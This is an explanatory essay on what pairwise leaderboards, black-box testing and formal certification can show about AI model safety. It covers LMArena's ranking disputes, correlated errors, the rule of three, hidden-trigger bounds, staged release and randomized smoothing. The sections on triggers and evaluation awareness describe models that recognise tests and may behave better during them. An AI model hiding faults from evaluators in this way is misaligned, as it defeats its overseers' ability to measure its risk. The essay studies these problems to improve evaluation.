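Ratings based on pairwise votes can mislead when preferences form a cycle. Suppose two thirds of voters prefer model X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. If every pair meets equally often, each model wins half its votes and all three get the same rating. The rating formula then predicts an even split for every pair, although the actual split is always two to one.

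A model's rank can depend on how often voters compare each pair of models. Suppose two thirds of voters prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. If voters compare every pair equally often, the three models get equal ratings. If they compare X and Y 3,000 times and the other two pairs 1,000 times each, the best-fitting ratings put X about 33 points above Z, and Z about 33 points above Y. X then leads the table even though two thirds of voters still prefer Z to X.

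The Arena shows some models much more often than others. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited 243 models from 42 providers, using records of about two million votes. They found that a single model from Google or OpenAI could appear in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with at most 3.3% for one from the small company Reka. They also counted 205 models that the site had effectively stopped showing without notice, which can leave too few contests connecting old and new models to compare them properly. LMArena, which runs the site, replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. Uneven matching makes the ranking less trustworthy if voters' preferences form cycles, though it doesn't show that they do.

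### Publishing only the best result

Singh and colleagues' most serious finding is that some companies could test several versions of a model privately on the Arena and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

Picking the highest of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because every score is partly luck and the highest probably reflects more good luck than the others. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

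In the researchers' simulation, publishing the best of 20 versions added about 50 points, enough to turn an even contest into a 57% win rate. LMArena objected that a larger figure, 100 points or more, came from an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. It estimates an advantage of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, or a win rate of just under 52%, and says this advantage fades as new votes arrive. It also points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes up lucky scores with real differences between versions, and that helping a company find its best version is part of a benchmark's job.

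That last disagreement probably explains much of the gap between 50 points and 11. LMArena counts only luck, whereas the simulation uses versions that may really differ. If a version wins because Arena voters like it better, its score accurately reflects their taste. But a company that can try 27 versions has a better chance of finding such a model than a rival that can try one, so the ranking partly reflects how many attempts each company had. LMArena says that every provider may test as many versions as its capacity allows and that it published its policy in March 2024. It has also promised that when a provider tests more than ten versions at once, it will mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in.

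LMArena runs the leaderboard, and several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on it, so both sides have an interest in the outcome. The overlapping margins of error support LMArena's claim that the identical copies performed alike, but they also mean luck alone can move a model four places.

### The best of a bad lot

Suppose that an evaluator has avoided all these faults and the order is correct. It may still be the answer to the wrong question.

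The philosopher Bas van Fraassen described this problem for scientific theories in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). Scientists can choose only among the explanations that somebody has thought of, and the best of these may be the best of a bad lot. They often conclude that the best available explanation of their evidence is true, but to justify that they need a further reason to think that the truth is among the candidates. Ranking the candidates more carefully doesn't provide one.

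Van Fraassen's argument also applies to chatbots, although a chatbot only has to be good enough for its job, not true. Knowing that C beats A and B gives no reason to think any of the three is fit for use. An evaluator has one advantage over van Fraassen's scientists, because she can often measure the winner's performance directly, while nobody can look up whether a theory is true.

Gautam and colleagues compared Borealis, a Norwegian model, with Google's Gemma 3 at four sizes, running each of 36 scenarios ten times. At the largest size, Borealis scored 6 points higher overall and had fewer critical failures, 15.3% against 22.8%. A buyer choosing between the two would have a fairly clear answer, though Borealis didn't lead in every category and had slightly more critical failures than Gemma on the language scenarios. But Borealis still averaged only 43.7 out of 100 and passed only 21.7% of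 the time. These results depend on the auditor and judge, and a gentler auditor might have produced better ones. Gautam and colleagues therefore say that their results are for experts to review and don't clear either model for use.

### Risks that every model shares

A risk that all the models share equally doesn't affect their order, however large it is. Suppose three models cause serious harm in 2, 5 and 9 of every 1,000 conversations in a test, but the test omits a type of request that adds 100 harmful conversations per 1,000 to each model's total. The true figures are 102, 105 and 109. The order and the gaps are unchanged, because subtraction removes the shared risk just as it removes common error. But the best model's true risk is 51 times its measured risk. The ratios between models also change, so the worst model, which appeared four and a half times as dangerous as the best, is only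 7% more dangerous.

The shared risk may also affect some conversations that would have gone wrong anyway. If it is independent of the other failures, a model with measured risk r and shared risk k has a total risk of r + k − rk, and the gap between two models becomes (1 − k)(r₁ − r₂). This is smaller than the measured gap but has the same sign, so the models keep the same order as long as k is below 1.

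*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
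|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average pair of models | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |

Every pair on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second agreed more often than random choice would predict. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design had more errors in common. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after accounting for company and design. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues, working at the same time with a different measure, also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

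Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, and when the official answer is itself mistaken, two good models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. These numbers therefore don't establish that the models share a defect in their training, but they do show that the answers of two models from different companies are far from independent.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

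Suppose models B and C each answer 2,000 questions with four options, and get 78% and 80% right. If their errors were independent and spread randomly over the three wrong options, both would be right on 1,248 questions and they would agree on a wrong answer about 29 times. An answer that both gave would be correct 98% of the time, so agreement would be excellent evidence that an answer was correct.

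In the earlier example with correlated results, both models were right on 1,447 questions and both were wrong on 287. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those 287, as the average pair did on HELM, they agree on a wrong answer 172 times. An answer they agree on is then correct 1,447 times out of 1,619, or 89%, which is still better than the 80% C gets alone. But an agreed answer is about five times as likely to be wrong as in the calculation that assumed independence. An evaluator who studies only the questions on which the models differ will miss those 172 errors.

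Shared errors can also distort the ranking when one of the models acts as judge. Kim and colleagues scored models on HELM by checking their answers against another model's answers instead of the official ones. Such a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it made the same mistake, and marks a correct answer as wrong when it got the question wrong itself. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated models that were more accurate. A panel of judges would help only to the extent that its members made different mistakes.

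### Comparison with an anchor

Defenders of comparison can reply that evaluators know how to check for most of these faults. They can give all the models the same practice and see whether the order changes, or repeat the test with another auditor. They can also enter the same model twice, as Singh and colleagues did, to see how large a gap luck can produce.

Evaluators can also include an anchor, a model or set of answers whose quality they already know. Gautam and colleagues tested ordinary models alongside copies altered to remove their tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A sound test should rate the originals as safer. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen run of the original scores higher than a randomly chosen run of the altered copy, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00 in every setting with a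 reasonably capable auditor and judge. This shows that the test responds to one kind of real difference in safety. A model that refuses dangerous requests may still give bad medical advice. SimpleAudit also has no safeguard against models that recognise a test.

The altered copies help to check the test but don't set a standard for use. An anchor known to be acceptable is more informative. If B has an acceptable record after two years of public use, evidence that C is no worse gives the official some information about C's level, provided that the record covers the use in question and that C hasn't inherited unnoticed flaws from B. This partly answers the bad-lot objection, because the evidence that B is acceptable comes from outside the ranking.

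Detecting errors that models share requires a reference free of those errors. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of model and judge against questions with known correct answers. People have to establish those answers without relying on another language model, which would probably make many of the same mistakes.

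## How much can testing show about a single black-box model?

An anchor is useful only if we already know how good it is. With black-box access, the obvious way to find out is to test the model many times and count its failures. A few hundred tests will measure a common failure fairly well. But the most serious failures tend to be rare, so tests often find none, and the evaluator has to decide how much evidence a run without failures provides.

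### What a clean run shows

Suppose C's developer retrains it and then sends it 1,000 new dangerous requests, and C refuses every one. If C fails on each request with probability p, and the requests are independent, the chance of no failures in n requests is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)^n

A model that fails once per 1,000 requests on average has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 requests without a failure, so C could easily be such a model. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

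(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1,000 requests without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that C's failure rate is at most 3 in 1,000, because a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of handling all 1,000 without failing.

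Showing that a failure rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 requests with no failures, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. If one request fails, the evaluator needs about 4.7/p requests in total, instead of 3/p, to support the same limit p.

Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for harm, how many patients it followed, and for how long. The first question also applies to chatbot tests, because a run counts as clean only if the judge would have noticed a failure. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* adds that the rule can overstate the frequency of a side effect that the trials never observed. This is because 3/n is an upper limit, not an estimate.

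### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem when they began using software to control aircraft and nuclear reactors. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions, or about once in ten billion hours. An engineer testing one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years, and a single failure would still be too little evidence for a good estimate of the rate.

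Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to fix 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini asked in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from a period without failures. Under their assumptions, a system that has run for T hours without failing has a T / (T + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. It therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another T hours, so the observer would have to see a billion hours without a failure to give even odds to a billion more. If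 someone tests for 1,000 hours and then claims a million, almost all of their confidence comes from what they believed beforehand.

A developer's success with earlier models gives only limited support for such a belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if n earlier products all met the standard, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Eight good products out of eight give 90%, which is well short of near-certainty. The formula also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

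An evaluator can test an AI model much faster than people use it, which is an advantage over flight software. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month in use, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, could meet their standard after 16 days of testing. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but pointed out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the method for telling right answers from wrong ones is trustworthy. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

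For chatbots, checking the answers is probably harder than generating the tests. A developer can generate 3 million test conversations, but a person who spent two minutes checking each one would need 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years. An AI judge could check them faster, but a test run with no reported failures wouldn't rule out the kinds of failure that the judge misses.

### Comparing two models that rarely fail

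Comparison removes errors common to both models, but it doesn't make rare failures any easier to find. Suppose B fails at rate p and C fails twice as often. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% two-sided threshold for ruling out luck. Under the normal approximation, the number of independent trials needed for each model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p + 2p) / (2p − p)² ≈ 24/p

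This result comes from arithmetic, not an experiment. If B fails once in 1,000 requests, each model must be tested on about 24,000 requests, eight times the 3,000 needed in a run with no failures. If B fails once in a million, each must be tested on about 24 million. Giving both models the same requests can reduce the number to about 8/p, but only if every request that makes B fail also makes C fail. Large differences are much easier to detect. If C failed ten times as often as B, about 1/p requests per model would be enough, although the approximation is rough with so few failures.

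The figure of 3/p makes absolute evaluation look a little easier than it is, because it assumes that the model never fails during the test. A model whose true failure rate is half the permitted limit has only a 22% chance of getting through 3/p trials without a failure. For an 80% chance, the true rate must be about a thirteenth of the limit. An evaluator who wants to pass models that are only just good enough will need many more than 3/p trials.

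*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller study designed to support both absolute and relative claims. If none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the rule of three would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases, so they also needed a comparison group. They calculated that 1,250 patients on the drug and 10,000 in the comparison group would give 80% power.

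### A trigger that the tests miss

The calculations so far have assumed that the test requests resemble real use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analyzes what can happen when they don't. He considers a model that behaves well except on certain inputs, called the trigger, which are rare in tests and common in use. One of his examples is a self-driving car tested almost entirely on clear roads and then sold to someone who lives where it snows.

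His main result uses four quantities:

- **ε** is the chance that a test input contains the trigger.
- **δ** is the chance that an input in real use contains it.
- **L** is the difference between the model's average harm on trigger inputs and on other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **m** is the number of tests.

Now imagine a safe model and an unsafe one that behave identically except on trigger inputs. Their risks in real use differ by δL. The chance that all m tests miss the trigger is (1 − ε)^m, and when they do, the evaluator sees exactly the same behaviour whichever model is under test. Whatever risk she estimates will be at least δL/2 away from the true risk of one of the two models. If each model is equally likely, she is that far out at least half the time, so her average error is at least δL/4. Therefore

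worst-case expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

Suppose the trigger appears in one test in 10,000 and in one real conversation in five, and L is 0.5. The unsafe model's risk is then 10 percentage points higher than the safe one's. After 1,000 tests, there is still a 90% chance that none contained the trigger, and the bound is 0.025 × 0.905, or about 2.3 points. After 30,000 tests, the bound drops to about 0.12 points, because there is a 95% chance that at least one test contained the trigger. This number of tests is 3/ε, as in the rule of three.

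*Fundamental Limits* is a single-author preprint and contains some mistakes. In a later proposition, Srivastava assumes a minimum difference between two outputs, then treats it as the maximum. His proof of a result about reading a model's internals includes an abandoned calculation. Neither mistake affects the bound above, which follows from standard steps. If anything, the bound is too low by a factor of two, since the estimate's distances from the two possible risks always add up to at least δL.

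The assumptions limit the bound more than the minor errors do. The evaluator must draw her tests at random from a fixed source and have no data from real use. The two models must also behave identically whenever the trigger is absent, but a real model might show some sign of its fault on other inputs. The bound also describes the worst case, and Srivastava says it doesn't imply that ordinary trained models have hidden triggers.

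Srivastava proves a smaller bound, (εL/4)(1 − mε), for an evaluator who chooses each test based on earlier answers. It applies to a trigger scattered so evenly over the possible inputs that no search strategy finds it faster than guessing. On average, such a trigger is no more common in real use than in tests, so this bound doesn't cover the car in the snow.

Srivastava states his theorems for the risk of one model, but the first argument often also applies to the difference between two models. Suppose B is known to be safe after years of use, and C is either equally safe or has a trigger. The difference between their risks is either zero or δL, and the tests can't show which. Knowing B's risk exactly doesn't help, because all the uncertainty is about C. If neither model's risk is known, the evaluator is at least as badly off.

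The bound does not apply to a comparison when both models have the same trigger and respond to it in the same way, because the shared risk cancels out. This might happen when C is a light revision of B, although the revision could have introduced a new trigger.

### Models that score exactly the same

In the extreme case, the trigger never appears in the tests, so ε is zero and the bound stays at δL/4 no matter how many tests the evaluator runs. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, August 2026) proves a separation theorem about a case of this kind, in which an input feature is always zero in the certification data. One model ignores the feature, and an otherwise identical model gives it a large weight.

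The two models give the same output on every certification example, so they have the same accuracy, the same calibration (how well their stated confidence matches how often they are right) and the same score on any other measure computed from those outputs and the correct answers. Once the feature appears in real use, the second model starts to make mistakes. Comparing these scores would have shown a tie, so the theorem is as much a problem for relative evaluation as for absolute evaluation.

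The feature doesn't have to be completely absent. When Shakhovska and colleagues let it vary slightly in the certification data, the difference between the models on one prediction-based check stayed below half a percentage point, but a measure of how strongly each model depended on each input still separated them clearly.

Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certifying a model against this kind of failure before release requires access to its internals. That is true if the evaluator may use only outputs on the certification data, but black-box access usually lets her try other inputs too. If she thinks of switching on the missing feature, or of driving the car in snow, she can find the fault without access to the internals. But she can't rule out every feature that nobody has thought of. Shakhovska and colleagues, like Srivastava, prove only that such a pair of models can exist, and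 they don't claim that deployed models typically contain a dormant feature.

### Models that recognise tests

For some models, the trigger for bad behaviour may be real use itself. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. If a model has this ability and behaves better in tests, the trigger is almost always absent during testing and present afterwards.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model read records of conversations and tasks from both, and answered up to five questions about where each record came from. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The models' scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

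The ranking of the models is less certain. In a smaller experiment, all six judge models rated records produced by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The ranking can therefore change depending on which models' conversations go into the test, although Li and colleagues correct for some of this.

Changing a test's format may not be enough to disguise it. According to *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), small models mostly recognise tests by their format, while models with around 12 billion parameters more often reason about the situation or remember the benchmark.

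A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave differently in it. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 35 openly available models and varied only the framing. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests and 13.2% of those with a warning that a grader would assess the response. But telling the models that the situation was real reduced compliance more, to 12.2%. The models seem to have become more careful when anything suggested that their answer mattered, rather than only when they were told of a test.

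The models also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. Describing the request as hypothetical raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30 points, while mentioning a grader or a real situation lowered compliance by up to 44 points in other models. Only 21 of 140 combinations of model and framing had a statistically significant effect. A model's ability to detect tests was also a poor predictor of its other behaviour, since only one of 15 correlations between the team's measures was significant.

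*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several other conflicting findings. In 2025, Abdelnabi and Salem adjusted models' internal representation of being tested and found that safety-related behaviour changed, though the size and direction of the change varied by model. In 2026, Knecht and colleagues added or removed remarks about being tested in the written reasoning of open-weight models, which had at most a small effect on the models' answers.

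Remarks about being tested are often rare. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that 11 of 15 models made them in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition tried. Li and colleagues, however, cite a report by Anthropic that the rate rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A low rate isn't very reassuring, because a model may recognise a test without writing about it. For this reason, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats its own very low rate as a lower bound.

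*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment (a judgement of whether a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions) because the model appeared to recognise the test.

An absolute claim about a model's failure rate is weaker if the model can recognise tests. If a model refuses all 3,000 test requests but recognises them as tests, the rule of three limits its failure rate only on requests it recognises as tests and gives no limit for real use.

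Comparisons can survive if both models recognise tests equally well. Suppose B complies with 8% of harmful requests in real use and C with 10%, but each complies with only 2% when it recognises a test. The results depend on how often they do so:

| | B's compliance in the test | C's compliance in the test | Apparently safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both recognise 80% of test requests | 3.2% | 3.6% | B |
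| B recognises 30%, C recognises 80% | 6.2% | 3.6% | C |

In the first case the order is right, but the gap has shrunk from 2 points to 0.4. In the second, C looks much safer than B only because it recognises more tests. This is a particular danger when a developer compares a new model with its predecessor. Li and colleagues found that newer models tended to be better at recognising tests, so the new model could look safer than the old one without being any safer. But their study measured how well models can recognise tests when asked, so it doesn't show how often this distorts real comparisons.

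### Moving the test into real use

Defenders of testing can reply that evaluators can observe a model in real use instead of relying on artificial tests. In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small share of its users, monitors the results, and expands the release only if they are good. Users then supply the inputs, so a trigger that is common in real use soon appears. If one conversation in five contains the trigger, 14 conversations give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Real conversations also contain fewer cues that could lead a model to treat them as tests. And if the developer assigns users to B or C at random, it can compare the two models under the same real conditions.

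Shakhovska and colleagues say that the separation theorem doesn't cover detectors that work during deployment, because these see the changed inputs. They built such a monitor, which works without access to the correct answers. Letting the model decline to answer when the monitor raised an alarm reduced errors by 28%.

But staged release only approximates the conditions that the rule of three requires, because the first users may differ from later ones. Srivastava shows that if the probability of any event differs by at most τ between a sample of use and actual use, the estimated risk can be off by a further τL. With a τ of 0.05 and an L of 0.5, that is 2.5 percentage points. An error of that size may be tolerable when measuring a common failure, but it is too large to show that a failure occurs less than once in a million conversations.

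Conversations aren't fully independent either. Suppose 1,000 users have 30 conversations each and the monitor finds no failures. The developer might claim a failure rate below one in 10,000, based on 30,000 conversations. But if a failure depends mainly on who the user is, the evidence is closer to that from 1,000 independent trials, and the limit is three in 1,000. The monitor will also miss some failures. If it catches only a third of them, the limit rises from 3/n to 9/n, so the developer needs three times as many conversations to support the same claim. More conversations won't help with kinds of failure the monitor can't detect at all.

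The model also has to stay the same while the developer collects the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm that fault might do. A developer who updates a chatbot every month can't simply add up the failure-free conversations from successive versions.

Each expansion also puts users at risk. A stage of 3,000 clean conversations leaves open a failure rate of one in 1,000, so a next stage of a million conversations could produce about 1,000 failures. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini say that society could set less strict requirements early in a system's operational life, provided that people treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk and don't overstate the technical evidence. That may be reasonable when a failure means a rude reply. When a single failure could kill people,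 monitoring would detect it too late, so the developer needs other evidence before release, such as a formal proof about the model.

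## What can be certified about a single model?

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried, which testing can't do. Several methods can prove something about a neural network, and they differ in what the prover has to know. Randomized smoothing uses only the model's outputs, bound propagation uses its weights, and other proofs also require someone to work out what the weights do.

### Randomized smoothing

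Someone who changes an image's pixels by amounts too small to see can often make an image classifier change its answer. Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one that provably ignores changes up to a certain size. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard version of the guarantee in 2019. It works like this:

1. Make many copies of an image and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
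2. Let the classifier label every copy. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label, A.
3. From the counts, work out pA, a lower limit on the chance that a noisy copy gets label A, and pB, an upper limit on the chance that it gets any one other label.
4. Calculate the radius:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The smoothed classifier gives label A to every image within distance R of the original, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

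To derive the formula, suppose the image changes by a distance d. The whole cloud of noisy copies also moves by d, but the old and new clouds still overlap. In the worst case, A's chance falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). A stays ahead until the two are equal, at d = R.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.33 and −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16, which is a small distance. A typical ImageNet input has about 150,000 pixel values. If these run from 0 to 1, a change of 1.16 spread evenly would alter each by 0.003, less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of 1.73, which is outside the guarantee.

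The evaluator must estimate pA by sampling. By the rule of three, if about 300 noisy copies all get label A, she can be 95% confident that pA is at least 0.99. This sampling is more trustworthy than a safety test because she makes the noise herself and knows that the draws are independent and come from the right distribution. The theorem then extends her result from random noise to every change within the radius, including those an attacker chooses carefully. Extra copies add little to the radius R, since 100,000 unanimous ones would raise it only to about 2.0. Stronger noise also increases the radius, as long as the classifier can still recognise the copies.

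Because the method needs only outputs, it works on fairly large classifiers. Cohen and colleagues used it on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a network of about 25 million parameters, and got a classifier that was correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 on 49% of test images. But each certificate covers one image and applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original. A certificate also doesn't show that label A is right, because an image that the classifier consistently mislabels gets one too.

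### Bound propagation

An evaluator who has a network's weights can use them to calculate limits on its output. She starts with a range of inputs and works out, layer by layer, the limits within which each neuron's value must fall. If every output within the final limits meets a requirement, the network meets it for every input in the range.

Suppose a tiny network has one input x, between 0.4 and 0.6, and its output must never exceed 0.2. One neuron computes 2x, another computes x + 0.5, and the output is the first value minus the second. The first value lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the second between 0.9 and 1.1, so the output is at most 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. This bound is too loose to prove that the network meets the requirement. The network does meet it, because its output equals x − 0.5, which never exceeds 0.1. The calculation paired the highest value of one neuron with the lowest value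 of the other, and no single x produces both.

Splitting the range gives a tighter limit. For x between 0.4 and 0.5 the limit is 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1, and for x between 0.5 and 0.6 it is 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2, which completes the proof. However, the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each input in a network with 20 inputs produces about a million pieces. Programs called verifiers use cleverer ways to tighten the limits, but the limits still get looser from layer to layer. A sound verifier never approves a network that breaks the requirement, though it may fail to approve one that meets it.

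Analysts often study a language model through a stand-in, a simpler network trained to reproduce the values in one layer using a short list of features. A feature is a unit or direction that the analyst takes to represent one concept. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses a verifier to check how closely such stand-ins match GPT-2, a small model from 2019. For each test sentence, Ladner and Althoff built a range containing every version with words replaced by synonyms, and proved a limit on how far the stand-in could differ from the model within that range.

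In an early layer, one kind of stand-in typically stayed within 1 unit of the model on every coordinate, but the model's own values also moved by about that much when words changed. In later layers the gap grew until, in the researchers' view, the features arguably meant little. Retraining the stand-in for one middle layer using the verifier's results as a guide cut the proven limit by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features were certain to stay among the strongest when synonyms replaced the original words.

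Each of these certificates covers a single layer. To certify the whole model, a verifier would have to carry the range of synonyms through every layer in turn. Ladner and Althoff report that verifiers don't yet scale that far, so they had to build each layer's range separately. There may also be little stability to certify, since GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of cases when one word was replaced with a synonym.

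### Proofs that use an understanding of the model

Bound propagation uses a network's weights but doesn't require understanding what they do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithm a network has learned, and Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this kind of knowledge to shorten proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

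Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers (the type of network behind today's chatbots) to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer and about 8,300 weights. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove a model's exact accuracy by trying them all. This requires no understanding of how the model works, but it is slow even for models this small and infeasible for a chatbot.

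The team examined the weights and found that the models put more attention on larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much on each number as on the one below it, and then copy the number that gets the most attention. The order of the four numbers hardly matters. The team could then prove that if a model handles certain simple sequences correctly, each with at most three different numbers, it also handles the more varied sequences related to them. An even shorter proof groups similar cases and assumes the worst within each group.

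| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group similar cases and assume the worst | 2 million | 70.2% |

The models are equally accurate in all three rows. The guarantee falls because a proof has to use the worst case for anything it doesn't calculate or explain. Better understanding therefore helps. Knowing that order hardly matters reduces the number of cases, which shortens the proof, and knowing how a part behaves rules out some worst cases, which strengthens the guarantee. The shortest proof, for example, uses the fact that some parts of the model barely vary with certain inputs. Without it, the guarantee would have been 34.9% for about the same number of operations.

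A proof therefore also tests the explanation behind it, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats proofs mainly as such tests. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied this test to a disagreement between two earlier teams. Both teams had studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine permutations, such as two shuffles of five cards into one equivalent shuffle, but they described the learned algorithm differently. Neither description alone gave a useful guarantee. A new explanation that drew on both gave a proof that ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists whether a network has just one correct explanation as an open question.

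People wrote these proofs by hand, one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to build them automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations in many layers with one shared list of features. Its main experiments used a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. The procedure gives informative limits for some single layers, but for the whole model the guarantee is so weak that it tells an evaluator nothing. The reason is visible in the formula for the error:

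error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error from this layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify an error. If K is 2 for every layer and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit on the total error after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times what one layer adds. In a real network, many of these errors may cancel out, but a proof can rely on that only if someone has shown why they do. Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem in their one-layer models and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel.

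One option is to accept an estimate instead of a guarantee. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. They start from a known distribution of inputs, summarise it by its averages, covariances and some finer measures of shape, and work out how each layer changes the summary. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this was in some cases over 100 times more efficient than sampling. Its advantage grew for rarer events, where ordinary testing needs millions of trials. But these networks had random, untrained weights, and although the estimate has a small average error, it doesn't put a guaranteed limit on the true value.

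### Access is not comprehension

Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021), from the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA and Johannes Kepler University Linz, argued in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* that neural networks can be certified because they are white boxes. A developer can trace every operation and reproduce it exactly. They wrote that a true black box would be impossible to certify, because an evaluator would have to try every input to be sure of its behaviour.

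Smoothing certifies a classifier's answers from its outputs alone, so the claim about black boxes is wrong. The claim about white boxes is partly right. Bound propagation produces certificates from a model's full weights without anyone having to understand how the model works, though it hasn't yet done so for a whole language model. The short proofs about models that find the largest of four numbers took more than access to the weights, because somebody also had to discover how the models find the answer.

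*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) explains that anyone with access can inspect all of a model's weights, but in general nobody can translate them into an account of how the parts work together to produce an output. At one weight per second, a person could read through one of the four-number models in under two and a half hours. Reading a language model with 14 billion parameters would take more than 440 years, and the reader would still have no such account.

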